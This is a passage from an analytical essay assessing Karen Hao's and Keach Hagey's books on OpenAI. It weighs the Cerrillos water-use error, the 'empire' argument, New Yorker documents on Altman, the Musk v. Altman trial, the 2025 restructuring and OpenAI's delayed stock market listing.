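Hao answered the criticism in a comment that same month. In her exchange with Masley, she wrote that the figure had seemed strange to her too. A Chilean colleague had asked the authority whether it had mixed up its units and got no answer, and local journalists and organisations had then corroborated the number, though they may have been repeating the same mistake. Undated slides on the website of UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, contain a similar claim, that the centre would use as much in a day as Cerrillos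 uses in a year. Hao was right to be suspicious, but she could have settled the matter by dividing the total by the population.

Hao (2025) published a correction on 17 December and took full responsibility. In the corrected sentence, the centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". She also corrected a projection that by 2027 AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year. The study she cited gave that range for withdrawals, which include water that power stations take in and then return. Its estimate for water lost to evaporation was about a tenth as large. Hao changed the verb to "use" and clarified that not all of the water is fresh.

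Masley also objects that 169 litres a second was the most Google could draw, not what it expected to draw. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had a similar limit and used about a fifth of it. On that basis he estimates that the Cerrillos centre would have added 3% to demand on the municipal system, which serves about 650,000 people. Hao replies that scientists have not agreed on any such reduction from the maximum for a centre that has not been built, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain.

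Her use of the maximum is defensible, because residents deciding whether to accept a project have good reason to care about its upper limit. But to judge the likely damage, readers also need the expected figure and some sense of scale. Even the maximum was only about a tenth of what the municipal system supplied in 2019.

The wider criticism is that the whole chapter leaves out this kind of context. Masley calculates that the 11.5 million gallons in Iowa would water about 14 acres of corn for the month, and he has found no place in America where a data centre's normal operation harmed access to water. Experts who spoke to WIRED were less sweeping. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell, said there was no nationwide crisis but that data centres would be "a big problem" in places already short of water.

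The error invalidates the chapter's most striking number and is a reason to check the book's other calculations before repeating them. It does not affect the reporting from Kenya, where TIME had seen the payslips, or the boardroom scenes, which Hagey also reported. The residents of Cerrillos still had a grievance, because Google had asked during a drought for the right to take as much drinking water as all of them together used at home.

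### The argument for calling it an empire

Hao's comparison rests on a chain of reasoning that goes roughly like this:

1. OpenAI believes that it must reach AGI first, so it builds ever larger models.
2. Larger models need more data, labour, energy and water, which AI companies take from people who have little say.
3. The companies excuse the taking by appealing to a mission to benefit humanity.
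4. A company that behaves this way resembles a colonial empire.

There is strong evidence that OpenAI pursued scale because it wanted to lead. Brockman told Hao in 2019 that falling behind would defeat the mission. OpenAI's researchers then popularised "scaling laws", which describe how models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. Deck quotes Altman's 2024 summary that the technology "got predictably better with scale, and we dedicated increasing resources to it".

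The evidence about taking resources is more mixed. OpenAI gathered text from across the internet and left the copyright disputes for later, and Sama's workers did not know at first that they were labelling text for OpenAI. But the best-documented fights over water involve Google, and the residents of Cerrillos got a vote and a court ruling.

The idea that the mission serves as an excuse is mostly Hao's interpretation. In the one direct example, OpenAI's spokesperson responded to TIME's questions about the Kenyan workers by citing the mission and then calling the filtering "a necessary step". However, Facebook also used Sama for disturbing work, and Google planned data centres in dry places, though neither promised to bring AGI to humanity. The mission may make such practices easier for OpenAI's staff to accept, but ordinary business reasons are enough to explain them.

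Hao has also become less cautious about why the mission exists. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, an interview from 2025, she said that Altman chose a nonprofit with a compelling mission because he could not compete for researchers on money. She cited a 2013 blog post in which he quoted the line "The most successful people build religions" and added that building a company seemed to be the best way to do so. The post suggests that Altman understood how a mission can help with recruitment, but it doesn't show that he disbelieved the one he adopted two years later.

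Reviewers disagree about the last step in Hao's argument, the comparison with empire. The Economist's reviewer thinks she "goes too far". Transformer's reviewer admires her portraits of the Kenyan workers but finds her repeated comparisons with slavery and colonialism distasteful, and worries that they trivialise both. Sama's workers applied for their jobs, unlike the people whose territory colonial powers conquered and ruled by force.

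Deck, who reviewed the book for The Nation, finds the argument compelling and notes that it builds on earlier scholarship about "data colonialism". A defender can say that Hao is comparing who decides, who gains and who loses, not the amount of violence. There is also a historical link in Kenya, which Hao told The Wall Street Journal had attracted technology companies partly because colonisation left it with an educated, English-speaking workforce. Still, a reader can accept everything she found there and call it exploitation without calling OpenAI an empire.

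Transformer also calls Hao's economics one-sided. She draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson to argue that technological revolutions promise progress but tend to reverse it for people without power. The reviewer answers that technology has raised life expectancy and living standards across society over time. Hao's claim seems wrong about the long run, and an account of AI's harms ought to weigh them against what its users gain. But gains that arrive decades later do little for the people harmed early on, and she is right that companies can choose between tools that replace workers and tools that assist them.

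Hao does not reject AI altogether. She praises Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, which asked its community for consent and then built a speech recognition system from about 200 hours of donated recordings.

### Hao's doubts about AGI

Hao told Democracy Now! that the concept of AGI is not "scientifically grounded", and that the conviction that it will come soon is "purely based on belief". She therefore calls the movement around it quasi-religious. Transformer objected that she was using the difficulty of defining intelligence to dismiss the whole idea, even though OpenAI defines AGI by the work it could do.

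Later events have greatly strengthened that objection. In October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation, found by its AI, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), says it came with a machine-checked proof. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), who maintain a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. AI agents now often finish software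 tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

None of this amounts to AGI as OpenAI defines it, but it is no longer reasonable to say that people who expect AGI rely only on faith. Hao's description better fits OpenAI in 2019, when the staff who bet on AGI had much less evidence. The new results also weaken her case for replacing large general models with small, task-specific ones. A small model may be enough for a radio station, but the recent breakthroughs came from companies that had pursued scale.

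The proofs have no bearing on what Sama's workers earned or how much water Google requested. They make Hao's worry about a few companies deciding for everyone else more pressing, since those companies now control something more powerful than she thought likely. The proofs also leave open how AGI would feed people who have no food now. Hao asked this of a researcher who expected AGI to make everything perfect. He wasn't sure, but he thought it might help the middle class, perhaps through cash payouts, and she asked him who would pay for them.

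## What documents, court testimony and OpenAI's own defence add

Hao and Hagey rely heavily on anonymous sources for what happened among OpenAI's leaders. Two bodies of evidence that depend less on such sources came out in the spring of 2026. On 6 April, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker that drew on internal memos and notes. Three weeks later, the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI began in federal court in Oakland.

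Someone taking notes in 2019 couldn't know what the notes would later be used to prove, and a witness under oath has to answer the other side's lawyers. But each side in a lawsuit picks the documents that help it, and nearly everyone involved has a stake. Amodei now runs Anthropic, and Musk has his own AI company. The New Yorker documents are also hard to check because the article includes only extracts.

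### The New Yorker documents

Farrow and Marantz spent a year and a half on the article and interviewed more than 100 people. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow praised Hao's and Hagey's reporting but said the evidence behind the accusations against Altman had mostly not been made public.

Sutskever compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages and other material for the board in 2023. He sent it as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. According to Tech Brew, one of his memos opens with a list of Altman's alleged habits, the first of which is "Lying". Amodei kept more than 200 pages of notes while at OpenAI. The *New Yorker* reporters found no single piece of conclusive evidence in either collection. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description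 of "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

The most important new material concerns Microsoft's 2019 investment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a long passage about it. Before the deal, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, and Altman agreed to the top one, which was to keep the merge-and-assist clause. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him and then made another colleague confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

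OpenAI's biggest investor had a contractual right to stop it from doing one of the things it promised in its Charter. This adds a specific term and a date to Hao's report that safety researchers were stunned by what Altman had promised Microsoft. It also weakens Brockman's 2019 claim to her that investors had agreed to put the mission first. It is a better example of OpenAI choosing money over the mission than anything in the two books.

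Amodei's recollection that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed" seems too strong. Microsoft's veto on mergers would not have prevented OpenAI from standing aside for a rival or lending it staff, and no rival had yet come close enough to AGI to test the promise. Amodei is also a biased witness. A Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima reports that he and his colleagues left over power and credit as well as safety. He wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", and his resentment is a reason to doubt that judgement, but it doesn't change what the contract allowed Microsoft to do.

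The article also adds detail to Jan Leike's complaint that his team had struggled for computing power. In 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the reporters that it got 1% to 2%. One researcher said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest machines, with the worst chips. Team members believed that OpenAI kept the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because, she said, the commitment had never been realistic.

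These figures come from interviews, so they are no stronger a kind of evidence than what Hao and Hagey offer. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon replied that the company's alignment team still exists and is one of its largest and "most compute rich" research programmes. That may be true now, but it would not show that OpenAI kept its 2023 promise. Leike called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool", which somewhat supports the claim that OpenAI used its mission to recruit and keep people. The New Yorker also reports that Altman told early recruits that OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit, and that programmers took large pay cuts to join. So people gave up pay because of what OpenAI promised, whether or not Altman believed the promise when he made it.

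Documents conflict on how Holden Karnofsky, a director when OpenAI created the capped-profit company, voted on the plan. He objected that it undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it, and a lawyer for the board warned that his dissent might give someone a reason to investigate further. The official minutes record an abstention. OpenAI gave the reporters the minutes and said several employees remember him abstaining. Karnofsky is Amodei's brother-in-law, so he isn't a neutral party either.

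After Altman was fired in 2023, the departing directors insisted on an independent investigation of him, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. The firm produced no written report, and OpenAI published about 800 words on the investigation in a press release. Altman told the reporters he believed every director who joined later had received a spoken briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie".

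The article contradicts very little in Hao's and Hagey's books. It adds a named source on the test of GPT-4 in India, former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton, who said the missing safety review "just was kind of completely ignored". It also fits Hagey's view of Altman's character, since Altman now blames a wish to please people and a dislike of conflict. When the directors pressed him after his firing to admit a pattern of deception, he reportedly told them, "I can't change my personality."

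The reporting shows that OpenAI needed money, and was tempted to raise it badly, even as a nonprofit looking for donors. A reader of the books could think the pressure began later, with Microsoft. While OpenAI was still seeking donations, its executives discussed getting governments to compete to fund it. Jack Clark, then its policy director, said Brockman's aim was to make it "kind of dangerous" for a country not to pay. OpenAI dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he wasn't serious, but the reporters had documents from the time as well as several people's memories.

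### Musk v. Altman

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He claimed breach of charitable trust, which means misusing assets given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment. He also accused Microsoft of helping. According to Snappr's *Musk v. Altman*, he asked the court to reverse OpenAI's change into a for-profit, force Altman and Brockman out, and send as much as $150 billion back to the nonprofit.

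The founders' emails, many of which the lawsuit and OpenAI had already made public, don't fit Musk's story very well. By 2017 the founders, including Musk, were discussing a for-profit company because they doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money. The talks broke down over who would control it. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit, and Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about that structure. At the end of 2018, after leaving the board, Musk wrote that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

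The emails reflect better on Altman than on Musk, though not entirely well. Within about 18 months of declaring his enthusiasm for the nonprofit, Altman was running a capped-profit company. The New Yorker reports that around the time he became chief executive, he also made a private pact with Brockman and Sutskever to resign if both of them thought it necessary. All three confirm the pact, but Altman disputes that he offered it in exchange for the job, and Brockman calls it informal and "purely altruistic". The nonprofit board was alarmed when it found out, because it was supposed to hold the power to remove the chief executive.

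Brockman's personal journal also came up at the trial. In an entry from late 2017, which court papers had already made public, he worried that saying they were committed to the nonprofit would turn out to be a lie if they became a for-profit three months later. He evidently didn't want to make a false promise, and he knew that the nonprofit's future was much less settled than Musk wanted it to be.

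Altman and the other co-founders said Musk had known of their plans all along, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Mowshowitz, who trusts Altman on very little, thinks Altman's version of the break with Musk is more accurate than Musk's.

The jury heard 11 days of testimony and arguments, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and the jury found that he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The Mendocino Voice (2026) explains that the claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the claim for breach of charitable trust.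 The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case. WMOT (2026) quotes her: "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict." Musk called the outcome a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal.

The verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question on their form, which was about timing. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, also reports that they did not rule on the merits. OpenAI can fairly say that the finding undercuts Musk's portrayal of himself as an uninformed donor. But the nonprofit owed its duty to the public, and whether one rich donor knew about the change has little to do with whether the change was good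 for everyone else.

### OpenAI's case for commercial funding

OpenAI's best argument is that it could not have pursued the mission on donations. Musk's $38 million was a large gift for a research charity but tiny beside the billions OpenAI said in 2019 it would need. Costs have grown a great deal since. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said Astra was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most of the computing for AI. Musk conceded the point about money in a 2018 email, even though he had every reason to prefer a cheaper answer. If OpenAI had stayed a pure nonprofit, it would probably have stopped building leading models.

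OpenAI once hoped to raise the money it needed without selling products. Willison (2026) quotes its 2019 announcement of the Microsoft deal, which described building a product as the most obvious way to cover costs, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI planned to license its technology instead, but three years later it released ChatGPT. OpenAI described the risk that products would change its focus about as clearly as any critic could, though the passage also shows that its leaders had thought about that risk and tried to avoid it.

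Altman has a separate argument for releasing products, which would hold even if they earned nothing. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he calls "iterative deployment" one of the company's best decisions. This means releasing early versions of a technology so that people can get used to it and "society and the technology can co-evolve". The argument has considerable merit, because a laboratory that worked in secret until it had AGI would give governments, schools and security experts no time to prepare, and would learn about misuse only when the stakes were highest.

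Brockman's account of late 2022 partly supports this defence. He told Stratechery that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to test its systems before launching GPT-4, and that it had been paying about 200 people to try the chatbot. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 around August but didn't release it until March. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have released the better model sooner. But during this wait, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. Altman's argument supports releasing systems early, but it doesn't justify skipping the review or failing to tell the directors.

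Brockman also denied that ChatGPT's success directly caused the 2023 firing. He blamed interpersonal tensions that the leadership had let build up, which is close to the narrower explanation that the two books support. He has an obvious interest in this account, since he lost his seat as chairman that day and was one of the people Sutskever had complained about.

OpenAI's broadest claim is that it carries out its mission through its business. Altman writes that without customers OpenAI "would just be a technology in a lab". Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI has kept changing its structure because no existing corporate structure fits what it is doing, but that its mission is "invariant". This argument is very hard to test, because if everything that strengthens the company also serves the mission, no commercial decision can count as a departure from it. Brockman says, for instance, that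 OpenAI cancelled its video generator, Sora, to concentrate on its core mission, but an ordinary software company that was short of computing power and wanted more business customers might well have done the same.

### The 2025 change of structure

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps legal control because it appoints the company's board. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the board's chair, Taylor (2025), valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion and wrote that this made the Foundation one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever. *OpenAI completes its for-profit recapitalization* (2025) puts the stake at 26% and reports that the Foundation also has a warrant,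 which gives it a right to more shares if the company grows enough. Microsoft got about 27%.

OpenAI had to negotiate with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the resulting safety commitments give the nonprofit Foundation a veto over new model releases. The Foundation also initially committed $25 billion to its charitable work. On paper, the veto is a stronger safeguard than the joint safety board was, because Microsoft has no say in it. But Farrow and Marantz report that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Nearly all the people who would have to stop a release are therefore also responsible for the company's growth.

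The change also removed the cap on investors' profits, and whether this was a good trade for the nonprofit depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. If OpenAI becomes only a very successful company, the first investors might never have reached the old cap of 100 times their stake, and the Foundation does better with 26% of the shares. OpenAI designed the cap for the case in which it builds AGI and earns unprecedented sums. The old rules would then have sent most of the excess to the nonprofit, while the new ones send most of it to shareholders. Mowshowitz calls the change part of "the second largest theft in human history", though he accepts that the capped structure was unsustainable in practice.

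In 2019 Microsoft had no special claim to any AGI that OpenAI might build. Under the 2025 agreement it keeps access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Fortune (2025) reports that this includes AGI models, and that an independent panel will verify whether OpenAI has reached AGI. In return Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and the deal lifted old limits on how OpenAI could raise capital. Willison notes that the clause ending Microsoft's commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI appeared to lapse in April 2026.

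### Investors and the delayed stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, when investors valued it at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. By September OpenAI was discussing another private funding round. Investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, and OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*.

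EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI had postponed its expected listing to the first half of 2027. In September, the company wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected, so it is now seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had raised about $11 billion of that by 2 December, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

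Hagey predicted in 2025 that nonprofit control would deter investors. So far, it has not visibly reduced OpenAI's valuation. Thrive Capital's share purchase in 2023 valued the company at $86 billion, and by June 2026 its valuation was about ten times higher. The nonprofit kept legal control throughout. Radar Digital links OpenAI's recent difficulties to operating losses almost 24 times as large as Anthropic's, which would worry investors under any structure.

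Hagey may still be right about something more basic. Investors kept funding OpenAI as it removed the terms they had most reason to dislike, including the profit cap and the limits on raising capital. They had also seen the board try to overrule the business in 2023 and lose within five days. Perhaps they tolerate nonprofit control because they don't expect the Foundation to use it against them. The valuations don't show whether they are right, and neither OpenAI nor its investors will find out until the Foundation's directors want to block a release that the company badly needs.

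More evidence could come out if OpenAI goes public. Farrow told The Verge that Delaware law would then let shareholders demand the records behind the WilmerHale investigation.
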